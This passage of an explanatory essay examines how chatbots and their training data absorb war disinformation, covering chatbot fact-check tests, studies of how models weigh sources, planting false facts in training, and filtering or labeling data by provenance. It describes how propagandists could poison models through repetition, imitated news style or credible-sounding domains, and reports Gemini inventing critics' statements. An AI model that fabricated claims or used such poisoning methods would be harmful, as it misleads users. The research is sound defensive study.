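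The models probably didn't learn the story from the March videos. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, the version in the test, in February 2026, and xAI released Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, so neither could have been trained on the videos. The timing is less clear for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. *ORQA* lists training cutoffs in the first half of 2025 for earlier models from the two companies, so the newer models' cutoffs would have to be at least nine months later to include the videos.

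Live search could have brought the story into any of the answers, and more fakes had appeared by the time of the test. The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bots use System of a Down concert announcement* describes a second wave in late May, when a Kremlin-linked bot network spread ten videos under the logos of outlets such as Euronews and NME. One used edited clips from Cameo, a service that sells personal greetings from celebrities, to suggest that Mustaine and others had refused to play at a festival supporting Pashinyan. But these videos portrayed System of a Down as the prime minister's paid ally, so they don't explain why Claude named the band's singer as a critic.

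Gemini also named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova as critics. CivilNet found no such statements by either of them, and neither appears in the fakes it describes, so it seems most likely that Gemini made these claims up. An older, genuine report best explains why Gemini named Tankian, whether the model had learned it or found it by searching. An answer that named Mustaine or Filth would be much stronger evidence that the fakes had influenced the chatbot, though it might have found them by searching rather than learned them.

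Timing can sometimes show whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training. A NewsGuard analysis from June 2025, on the website of the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, found that six of 11 chatbots repeated a false claim about the Israel-Iran conflict six days after it first appeared. Developers don't retrain and release a model in six days, so the chatbots must have found the claim by searching or picked it up from the question.

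### What changes after a fact check

Full Fact used timing more systematically by asking chatbots about fake content and false claims both before and after it published its fact checks. It began in February 2026 and reported 39 major errors in five months (Full Fact, 2026). Once a fact check was published, some models corrected themselves and cited it, while others were still wrong.

A correction that cites a new article almost certainly came from search. An error that persists is harder to explain, because the chatbot may not have searched, may have misread the article, or may have found more pages that supported the false claim. The 39 errors are also only a count, so they don't show how often chatbots make such errors, and they cover subjects as different as wars and royal quarrels.

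OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested their models through the API, the interface for software developers. Search may work differently there than in the ordinary chatbot. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* gives an example from an audit of how AI models handle questions about Iran in Persian. After publishing the audit, the researchers learned that their testing platform used its own search index for some models instead of the models' own search. They rebuilt the study and ran it again.

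Other recent results are more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concluded in August that chatbots did "surprisingly well". NPR used NewsGuard's fact checks and asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled in June. A good search result is often enough to answer written questions about recent events like these. They don't test whether a model can recognize a picture of the Tianjin explosion captioned with another city's name.

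### Training on the picture itself

The chatbot tests can't isolate the effect of pictures on training because the testers didn't control what the models had learned. The bushfire experiment controlled this, but only for text. Researchers could extend it to pictures by training copies of an open vision-language model on different versions of an invented event, such as the Port Maren strike.

| Copy | Training material about the event |
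|---|---|
| A | Old explosion photograph with the caption "Missile hits Port Maren hospital" |
| B | The same photograph with its correct place and date |
| C | The same photograph with a caption written by software |
| D | The false caption alone, with no picture |
| E | An AI-made picture with the false caption |
| F | A news article that accepts the photograph as real, with no picture |

The researchers would switch search off and ask each copy of the model what happened in Port Maren, first without a picture and then with one. They would also need to ask questions that depend on the event indirectly, such as where the town's ambulances should take patients, and include a round in which someone disputes the answer. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance. Instruction tuning on clean data would show how much of the effect remains in an assistant.

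The most important comparison is between copies A and D. If both said equally often that the strike happened, the picture would have had no effect, and developers could treat false captions like any other false text. If A said so more often, or kept defending the claim when challenged, developers would have a reason to check when a picture first appeared online before training on its caption. Comparing A with E would test the guess that a reused photograph does less harm than an AI-made one, provided the old photograph also appeared in the training data with its true caption.

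## Whether models learn which sources to trust

Models might learn on their own to discount pages that carry false captions and invented reports, which would give developers less to worry about. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and facts from an accurate source help it predict many other texts. If an honest newspaper reports that the missile hit the Port Maren warehouse, that fact also helps the model predict later articles about the owner's insurance claim and the rebuilding. Invented stories don't help in this way unless other sites copy them. Over trillions of tokens, a model might therefore start to learn more from text that resembles the honest newspaper's.

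Trust in a source can mean two things. Trust while learning is how much training on a source's text changes what a model asserts. Trust while reading is how much a model relies on a source whose text is in its prompt, for example after a web search. Most studies measure trust while reading because that requires no training, but only trust while learning affects what a model stores in its weights.

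### Random tags and hidden names

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trusts some sources more than others while learning, using sources it could know nothing about. Each source was a random six-character tag. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced the names with random aliases, and trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

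| Stage | Tag | Meaning of the statement | Question and answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In stage 1, the answers always fit the person named under the reliable tag, never the one named under the unreliable tag. Stage 2 had new aliases and no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. But the model later answered questions about the new aliases better if the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training on earlier text changed how much the model learned from later text.

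The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size, and it also appeared in Llama 2 7B. The effect may have grown partly because larger models have learned more facts, since a model can't use "bgn is Darwin" unless it has already learned who Darwin was.

The result for an unfamiliar source is less encouraging. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They can't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. But if the result holds for web pages, a new propaganda site would not be at a disadvantage for having no track record.

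A model can also learn false statements from a source that is usually right. In another version of the experiment, statements with the reliable tag were true for 95% of the aliases, and statements with the unreliable tag were false for 95%. The model absorbed the reliable tag's false statements more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers in training contradicted those false statements.

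A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity couldn't tell which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably wasn't looking up the source when it answered. It seems more likely that stage 1 changed how the weights responded to new text, so that learning a statement with the reliable tag also improved the answers that depended on it. If so, an assistant might learn more from one newspaper than another and still be unable to report where a fact came from.

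These results all came from toy data. The effect also mostly disappeared unless the person's name came at the end of the statement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that someone still needs to reproduce it with the kind of text real models learn from.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, came closer to real text by using writing styles instead of random tags. They invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of each, for instance one in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a social media post. After training Llama 2 7B on both, they counted how often it gave the newspaper's version the higher probability:

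$$\Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,p(s_{A,i}) > p(s_{B,i})\,\right],$$

where $s_{A,i}$ and $s_{B,i}$ are the two versions of fact $i$. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

Models favored newspaper style over social media style 61% of the time and over the style of novels 64% of the time, but favored newspaper style and scientific reports equally. They favored correct spelling over bad spelling 60% of the time. The preference for newspaper style over social media grew with model size and reached 77% in one model with 6.9 billion weights. Models still favored newspaper style over that of novels when the test sentences were written like a novel, so matching the style of the test doesn't fully explain the preference.

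To look for the cause, Li, Cao and colleagues then attributed some biographies to two made-up newspapers, starting each with "According to" and the newspaper's name. Other texts, which named no source, supported one newspaper's version more often than the other's. The model came to favor that newspaper, including on people about whom there was no other evidence.

This is a problem for the hopeful argument because the model favors sources that agree with the rest of its training data, and agreement is a sign of accuracy only if that data is mostly accurate. On most subjects it probably is. But for Port Maren, thirty sites carry the hospital story and one or two describe the warehouse, so a site that spreads the hospital story would look more dependable.

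There has been less work on larger models. When Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on false facts, varying how credible the invented documents looked had no strong effect on what the model learned. This is consistent with the weak effect of their disclaimers. But each model was trained on up to 40,000 documents about one false fact, with no competing account among them. That much repetition might have outweighed any difference between sources. A war report on a few dozen pages falls somewhere between that and a single tagged statement, and the two experiments don't show which it resembles more.

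### The SMeL Test

Much more evidence exists on how models judge sources they read in a prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Some imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times or Wikipedia, and others imitated Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction or unsigned conspiracy tracts. Each document was labelled with its supposed source, and the prompt instructed the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

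In the simplest task, the only relevant document came from a bad source, so the model should have declined to answer. Another task paired a good source with a bad one that gave a slightly different number. In the summary task, the model wrote about the subject from one good and one bad source, and any fact it took from the bad one counted as an error. The table gives the range of error rates for 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned tracts.

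| Model | Bad source alone | Good and bad sources conflict | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% | 20–46% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–42% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% | 5–25% |

All the models could identify the better sources when asked, but they often didn't apply that distinction. For example, Gemini began one summary with a warning that fan fiction is creative writing and should be used with caution, then included the name of a grant program that existed only in the fan fiction.

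The task with one bad source is the closest to a data void, and it produced by far the most errors. Three of the four models repeated the bad source's claim almost every time. An assistant whose search for Port Maren finds only the fabricated report would be in the same position, although models may be more careful with a report of forty deaths than they were with the test's invented agencies.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. The other three models date from the first half of 2025 and are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do better, which was clearly true when sources conflicted. The summaries fit that conclusion less well, since o3 used facts from 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned tracts more often than GPT-4o did.

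The scoring also counts some cautious answers as errors. On pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, Gemini had an error rate of 24%, but that includes the "I don't know" answers it gave 22% of the time. For a war report, answering "I don't know" would be much better than repeating the false version.

### Newer models and real news outlets

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, using 132 real news outlets. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that one of the outlets had given a different figure, and asked again. If models trusted reliable outlets more, figures from those outlets should have shifted the answers more.

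The models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable outlets. The correlation between an outlet's reliability and how much the models' answers changed was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship, and for the outlet's popularity it was 0.07. GPT-5's correlation was also 0.03. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures, and GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. But this resistance depends on already knowing the correct answer, so it doesn't protect a model from false figures about events after its knowledge cutoff.

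Asking models to rate each outlet before answering again helped to distinguish not knowing which outlets are reliable from not using that knowledge. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with professional ones, so they misjudged some outlets but knew a fair amount about reliability. Their changes of answer had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also used only part of what they knew. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding the rating step to search-based assistants because it requires almost no extra resources, though even with it the correlation between changes of answer and professional ratings rose only to 0.09.

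Telling a model how accurate a source is doesn't reliably make it weigh the source accordingly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed it in 1% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20% and 59% when it was 90%, which is a sensible response. Qwen followed it in 26% to 28% of cases regardless of the stated accuracy. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two reasoning models still moved toward the suggestion of a predictor that the prompt described as right 0% of the time.

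### One social media user, quoted twice

The type of source matters more than these results suggest when a model has to choose between two claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or company. They measured how far source labels changed the probability of answer $A$:

$$P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources}).$$

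The models favored government agencies most, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Models also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. This order would be a sensible default in many countries, but not in a war. It would, for example, rank the Russian Ministry of Defense above a nurse who posts anonymously on social media that the Port Maren hospital is undamaged.

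Repetition then reversed the order of preference. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim presented in several ways, and measured how much preference changed on average compared with a single social media table.

| How the social media claim appeared | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| In two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 |
| In two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
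| In one table that named both users | 6.2 |

When the social media claim appeared in two identical tables, every model switched to it, even when both tables came from the same person. When a single table attributed the claim to two users, which is better evidence than one person repeating it, the models kept the government's claim. So the models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of witnesses, whereas historians count a hundred copies of a source as one source.

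A prompt that told models to ignore simple repetition only partly worked. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table and added a prompt about credibility. Together, these cut the effect of repetition by almost four-fifths. A search that returns thirty copies of one story creates the same kind of repetition, but the tests were forced choices between tables, with no reasoning steps, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in an ordinary assistant.

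### The name at the top of the page

Outlet names can strongly affect how a model chooses or rates articles. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names among the articles, the choices of most of the larger models followed the names. Telling the models not to favor any source had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger.

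Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a similar effect in vision-language models. They showed the models pictures of news pages that differed only in the outlet's name at the top and asked whether each page was a credible news source. In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of "Yes" against "No" ranged from about 555 to 1 for the New York Times (log-odds of 6.32) to about 1 to 98 for the National Enquirer (log-odds of −4.59). The model's ranking of outlets was close to that of professional ratings, but it favored "Yes" for the Daily Mail despite that outlet's low rating.

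The researchers then varied the evidence as well as the outlet. A page from a highly rated outlet kept a positive score (1.58) even when the article relied on anonymous sources and sensational language, while a well-sourced tabloid article got a negative score (−1.00). Overall, the outlet affected the score 1.8 times as much as the evidence did. The model could detect the difference in sourcing when asked directly, so it wasn't simply misreading the page.

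I expect some of that gap comes from the question, which asked about a "trustworthy news source" and so made the source's name a reasonable basis for the answer. Other wordings changed the size of the effect but not its direction, and telling the models to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%. The outlet outweighed the evidence in only five of the seven models tested.

Both studies measured which sources models trust when reading, but these preferences must have come from some stage of training, and nobody knows exactly how. Khan and colleagues searched ten training datasets for outlets mentioned near the phrase "journalistic standards", and the counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared near the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. Two assistants built from the same Llama base model had markedly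 different preferences, so later training matters too.

### Borrowed names and borrowed style

A propagandist can exploit learned trust by imitating whatever the model associates with good sources. During pretraining, that is mainly style, because unless developers add source labels, there is little evidence of a text's source besides the writing and any names in it. The biography experiment suggests that a model would learn a false claim somewhat more readily from a report written like a news agency story than from a casual post.

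An outlet's name and web address matter more when an assistant searches the web. Khan and colleagues found that many models treat the two alike if they look similar, and they warn that impostors could exploit this. Relying on appearance can also put real outlets at a disadvantage. One model preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X. In Liao and Cao's test, a logo alone, with no readable name, changed the scores. The fake videos about Armenia carried the logos of Euronews and NME, presumably to fool people, but a vision-language model might react to them in much the same way.

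Repetition can have some of the same effect as imitation, because sites that repeat one another's stories start to look consistent with the rest of the data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could poison a model this way without anyone intending it. Getting a false story into a genuinely reliable outlet would probably be more effective than repetition or imitation, judging by the results for the tag that was right 95% of the time.

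Models can also give honest sources too little weight for the same reasons. A small local site with the only accurate report from Port Maren would not be well known, might not have a polished style, and would not have many other pages agreeing with it.

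## Whether training data can be filtered and weighted by provenance

Models only partly learn which sources are reliable, so developers may have to judge some sources themselves. They could exclude pages from blocklisted websites, score every page for quality, give sources different weights, or label each page with its source. Suppose forty sites copy the false post about the Port Maren hospital. The table shows how each method would probably treat the copies.

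| Method | Likely effect on the forty copies | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing listed domains | Removes copies on listed sites and keeps the others | A current list, with a reason for each entry |
| Scoring pages for quality | Keeps the well-written copies | A fast classifier |
| Weighting by reliability and independence | Counts the copies as one report, if software recognizes them | A reliability estimate for each source, and a way to detect copying |
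| Labeling pages with their source | Keeps all forty, each marked with its site | Web addresses, which crawls already record |

### How TildeOpen filtered Russian propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde tried the first of these methods on TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion weights that it trained on 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe one rule for websites and another for topics. As far as they know, no one had filtered a language model's training data for state propaganda in this way before.

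The website rule applied to every language. The developers removed sites on public blacklists and their own lists, including outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network. They describe complying with the EU restrictions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers added a topic filter for Russian only. They sorted the documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

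Bergmanis and colleagues justify the rule by pointing to Russian law. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a sentence of up to 15 years, and a law from December 2022 restricts what people can publish about LGBT subjects. Russian pages on these topics are therefore likely to give the state's view, whatever their writers privately think. Bergmanis and colleagues say the other languages in their data come from countries where people can express different views, though that seems too generous in the case of Turkish, one of the 34 languages.

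The argument about Russian law is good, but a topic rule is a crude response to it. Word clusters can't separate a ministry's article about a missile strike from one by exiled Russian journalists or by a Russian-speaking resident of Kharkiv. Removing all three leaves the model with less Russian text about the war, and so fewer true accounts to counter any propaganda that gets through. The developers acknowledge that they may also have lost social and cultural detail from places such as forums.

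Nobody has measured whether TildeOpen's filter worked. Training a second model without it for comparison would have cost too much, and the developers didn't test for political bias, partly because no suitable test exists for most of the model's languages. TildeOpen did well on tests of grammar and reading comprehension, but those don't show whether the filter worked. The developers warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

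The developers could run easier checks. They could read a random sample of the removed documents and count how many were propaganda, or train two small models, one with the missing 5% and one without, and ask both about the war.

The website rule is the easier of the two to defend, because anyone can check whether a listed site belongs there. Its main weakness is that unlisted sites copy text from listed ones. Most of the Chinese state wording that Waight and colleagues found was on sites that such a list would miss. Blocking sites from live search also made little difference in the Global Disinformation Index's small test.

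### Why quality filters keep fluent falsehoods

TildeOpen's developers also used ordinary quality rules, which apply to text from any site. They removed a document if it had fewer than 50 words, if more than 23% of its characters were capitals or more than 11% were digits, or if it had too much or too little punctuation. These rules are good at catching menus, price lists and garbled text. But replacing "warehouse" with "hospital" throughout an article would hardly change any of these numbers, so the true and false versions would pass or fail together.

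More elaborate filters have the same limitation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds. Some developers train a simple classifier to pick pages that resemble a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. Others keep pages that an existing language model predicts well, or have a large model rate each page for qualities such as educational value. All of these methods use only the page itself, and a fluent writer can describe either version of the Port Maren strike in the same encyclopedic style.

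A quality filter could still improve accuracy indirectly if careful writers also tend to be truthful. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, a model with 1.6 billion weights scored 35.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Training on only the top-scoring 70% of documents raised the score to 37.8%, but so did training on 50% more data without the extra filter. Each score comes from a single training run and a test of at most 1,000 questions, so the gain could be due to chance. TruthfulQA also covers popular myths that many reliable pages correct, whereas no such pages correct the Port Maren story.

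Scoring truth directly would take much more computation. In the same study, having a model write a two- or three-word topic for every document took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model. A truth score would also require finding independent evidence for each claim.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google proposed estimating a website's reliability from the correctness of its facts. They wanted a better signal for web search and didn't use it to train a language model. The paper defines a site's accuracy as the probability that a fact it states is correct, so a site isn't penalized for stating few facts, as long as they are correct.

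Software first extracts facts from pages as triples, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The method then works in a loop:

1. Give every site a starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Estimate how likely each stated fact is to be true, giving more weight to sites with higher accuracy.
3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of its facts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

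Rating sites by whether their facts are true is circular when the facts are themselves judged by which sites state them. The method can still get started because the web repeats so much information that accurate sites mostly agree with one another.

The extraction software also makes mistakes, and a simple version of the method would attribute them to the websites. In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs of varying quality process these pages and two others that don't mention his nationality, and they extract each answer 12 times. Dong and colleagues broke such ties by estimating the programs' reliability separately from the pages' reliability.

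"Knowledge-Based Trust" estimated the accuracy of about 119 million pages using 2.8 billion triples, which are facts extracted from the web. The researchers checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of popularity based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The method could therefore help identify a small local news site near Port Maren as accurate even if it isn't well known.

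The method is harder to apply to breaking news than to nationalities and birthdays. Starting the loop from known facts, including those in the public database Freebase, roughly halved the method's squared error. But no database holds a reliable record of last night's missile strike. Three-quarters of the pages also yielded fewer than five triples each, which is very little evidence for judging a source.

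A site could earn a high score on easy facts, and that score could then lend credibility to a false war report. Twelve of the 100 hand-checked sites had too few facts beyond trivial ones, such as the language of Hindi films. A defense ministry may also name its generals correctly but be wrong about what its missiles hit. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh testimony, says that a source's reliability depends on the claim and cites this as a core limit of giving each source one overall rating. It credits the point to Ashkinaze and colleagues.

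### Forty copies against three reports

Copying is the most serious problem for reliability weighting. Suppose the hospital and the warehouse are the only possible answers and start out equally likely. The forty sites with the hospital story are each 60% reliable, and three reporters who visited the warehouse independently are each 80% reliable.

Under the basic formula that Dong and colleagues start from, each independent source with accuracy $A$ multiplies the odds of its answer by $A/(1-A)$. That is 1.5 for each copy and 4 for each reporter. If a developer counts every copy as an independent source, the odds for the hospital against the warehouse are

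$$\frac{1.5^{40}}{4^3} \approx \frac{11{,}060{,}000}{64} \approx 170{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the developer counts the post once, as a historian would, the odds for the warehouse against the hospital are

$$\frac{4^3}{1.5} \approx 43 \text{ to } 1.$$

Both calculations use the same reliability estimates, so the answer changes only because the number of witnesses changes. Software that finds some of the copies would give a result between the two.

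| Number of times the post counts as a witness | Favored answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warehouse | 43 to 1 |
| 5 | Warehouse | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | Warehouse | 1.1 to 1 |
| 11 | Hospital | 1.4 to 1 |
| 20 | Hospital | 52 to 1 |
| 40 | Hospital | 170,000 to 1 |

Software that recognized 29 of the 39 reposts would therefore still leave the answer nearly even. If the loop then accepted the hospital story, it would make the error worse by raising the accuracy scores of the forty sites and lowering those of the three reporters, so the reporters would count for less the next time.

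These odds are far too extreme for real news. The three reporters might all have relied on the same official, and nobody knows the reliability of an anonymous post to the nearest 10%. But the conclusion about copies doesn't depend on the exact figures, because even weak evidence outweighs strong evidence if it is multiplied enough times.

Dong and colleagues say that methods for detecting copying existed, but none yet worked for billions of web sources. Developers now routinely remove near-identical text, but rewritten copies are still hard to detect.

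Some newer systems rely on the same assumption about agreement when a model answers from retrieved pages. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each page by how close its meaning is to that of the other pages, then tells the model which pages look most credible. On one set of questions, this raised the accuracy of a small Mistral model from 60.3% to 63.5%. Adila, Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may favor bad pages when more than half are unreliable. They consider this rare, but it would happen in a search about Port Maren that returned forty copies and three reports.

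Asking a model to judge its sources hasn't helped much either. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model rate the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers raised its TruthfulQA score from 85.03 to 85.19.

A developer who had good weights would still need to put them into training. One way is to multiply each document's penalty by its weight $w_i$, so that training minimizes

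$$-\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(\text{text}_i).$$

In the simplest case, the model's probabilities then match each account's share of the total weight. Without weights, the forty copies would give "hospital" a probability of 93%. If each copy had a weight of 1/40, the post would count as one report out of four and the probability would fall to 25%, still well above the 2.3% that the odds of 43 to 1 imply. To reach 2.3%, the developer would have to give all forty copies together about 7% of the weight of one reporter's article.

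### Source labels in the training text

Developers who label pages by source don't have to decide in advance which sources are good. They keep each page and put its source next to the text, so that the model can learn how sources differ.

Gao and colleagues placed a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The model used this line to predict the document but wasn't trained to predict the line itself. They left the addresses out of the last 10% because users don't normally start a question with a web address. Without that final stage, the average score across ten tests fell from 56.7% to 50.3%.

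A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on text labeled with its web address did as well as one trained on 50% more data without labels. The labels add almost nothing to the cost, because datasets built from web crawls often keep the addresses.

Random codes worked as well as real addresses, as long as every page from one site had the same code. The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping a site's pages together, and it doesn't require the model to know the site's reputation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model might learn to prioritize useful sources, or might organize its knowledge better without judging quality, but their experiments don't show which.

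Readable addresses also create a risk. A model trained with them scored 7.3 percentage points higher on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site than when it began with 4chan's. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" also raised its score. A propagandist might exploit this by choosing a domain name that sounds like a news agency. Random codes would prevent that, because the domain name would never appear in the training text.

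Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, used labels to let a model cite the document it learned a fact from. They inserted a short identifying code into each of 100,000 documents and continued pretraining an existing model on them. They then used some of the documents to teach the model to answer questions with a citation, and tested it on the rest.

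The method achieved what the paper calls reasonable attribution. If it worked on news, an assistant could name the page behind its claim about Port Maren, and a reader could check who wrote that page. But the documents contained invented biographies, and each fact appeared in only one document, so the experiment did not test how the model handles conflicting accounts or cites a fact repeated on forty pages.

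Later work has mostly concerned efficiency. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up pretraining and that combining web addresses with quality scores gave no further gain. That is a little discouraging for a simple label such as "reliable", though the study didn't test trust. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model trained with each document's content type, language, domain and source placed before the text, so labels are practical at scale.

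*MAPLE* (2026) comes closest to the subject because it used news text. It found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping web addresses in pretraining, even when the model also had such information when answering. But it tested questions whose answers depend on the country, and it didn't include false reports. It also suggests adding publication dates, which could help a model separate a first news report from a later correction.

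Labels may make models worse at answering short questions. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels became worse at inferring hidden context from a small amount of text. A question like "What happened in Port Maren?" gives the model very little text from which to infer context.

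None of these studies tested whether labels protect a model from false news. There is some evidence that models can be trained to believe text with a particular marker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept facts placed inside a special tag in the prompt. They adopted 74% to 100% of facts from two public datasets without citing the prompt as their source. Making a model doubt marked text seems harder. Slocum and colleagues put disclaimers on false documents, but these did little to stop models from learning plausible claims.

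A direct test would use invented news outlets. Researchers could train a model on labeled reports about many events, with one outlet usually right and another usually wrong, and include independent accounts that show which was right. They would then add a new event that the two outlets describe differently. After a final training stage without labels, they would check whether the model favors the better outlet's account, and whether it still does when the training data contains forty copies of the worse outlet's account.

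### What a signed photograph proves

Labels and weights are only as reliable as the information about a source, and a crawler can easily collect a false date or author. Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, are meant to make that information harder to fake. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group backed by technology companies, writes the standard for them.

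A camera or editing program digitally signs the record, which is tied to the file's contents. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the two no longer match. Google's Pixel 10 phones, some Sony cameras and several Adobe programs at least partly support the system.

| Question about a photograph from Port Maren | What a valid credential can establish |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since it was signed? | Whether the file still matches the signed record |
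| What device or program made it? | Which one signed the record |
| When and where did someone take it? | The time and place the device recorded, if the record includes them |
| Did anyone edit it with AI? | Edits that participating software recorded |
| Is the caption true? | Nothing directly, though the recorded time and place may contradict it |
| Did someone stage the scene? | Nothing |

Credentials could therefore be useful against miscaptioned pictures. If the camera had recorded Tianjin and 2015, a caption about Port Maren would contradict that record. But a soldier can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene, and a camera that signs its photographs can photograph a fake picture on a screen. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper for libraries, archives and museums, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) state that trusting a source's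 authenticity doesn't mean trusting that its content is true.

The credentials also have to reach the training set. Murray and Sternfeld write that websites and social media platforms have often stripped archives' metadata from files or separated it from the content. They report no test of Content Credentials in a web crawl. Extracting only the text from a page would discard the credentials along with the pictures. Resizing pictures for training would usually create new files, which would lose the credentials unless the software copied them across. A developer could avoid these losses by keeping the original file, or by checking its credentials during crawling and storing the result.

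A record kept outside a file can survive when the file's own metadata is lost. A British project called ARCHANGEL stored fingerprints of archived videos on a blockchain, a shared ledger that several institutions maintain. The fingerprints could reveal tampering even after someone had saved the video in another format. The trial was limited to 256 minutes of video, and every participating archive needed staff and equipment to run the system.

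The white paper came out of a working group led by the Library of Congress. It asks libraries, archives and museums to do four things:

- fund research that adapts their provenance methods to AI and keeps people involved in decisions
- work together on shared tools and standards
- press technology companies for open standards that don't depend on one vendor
- publish results quickly, including failures

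These requests concern the institutions' own collections. The paper also describes how a museum could let an AI system search its records directly, so that answers about an object draw on the museum's current provenance information. That would help with retrieval but leave the model's weights unchanged, and the paper doesn't propose rules for filtering AI training data.

### Witnesses without institutions

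The main objection to all these rules is that they favor people who already have standing, as archivists have found with provenance. The nurse who posts that the Port Maren hospital is undamaged may not have a phone that signs pictures. If she does, the time and coordinates in the record could help soldiers find her. Murray and Sternfeld warn that this kind of data can endanger people, and that a record that seems harmless now may become dangerous when someone combines it with others.

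The rules also give power to whoever writes the lists. TildeOpen's topic rule removed Russian pages about history as well as war, although history is part of what Russia and Ukraine dispute. Commercial ratings have their own biases. Liao and Cao describe Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating service that researchers often use, as contested and centered on English-speaking countries. They also warn that people could exploit models' reactions to a source's name to make bad content look respectable or to suppress good content.

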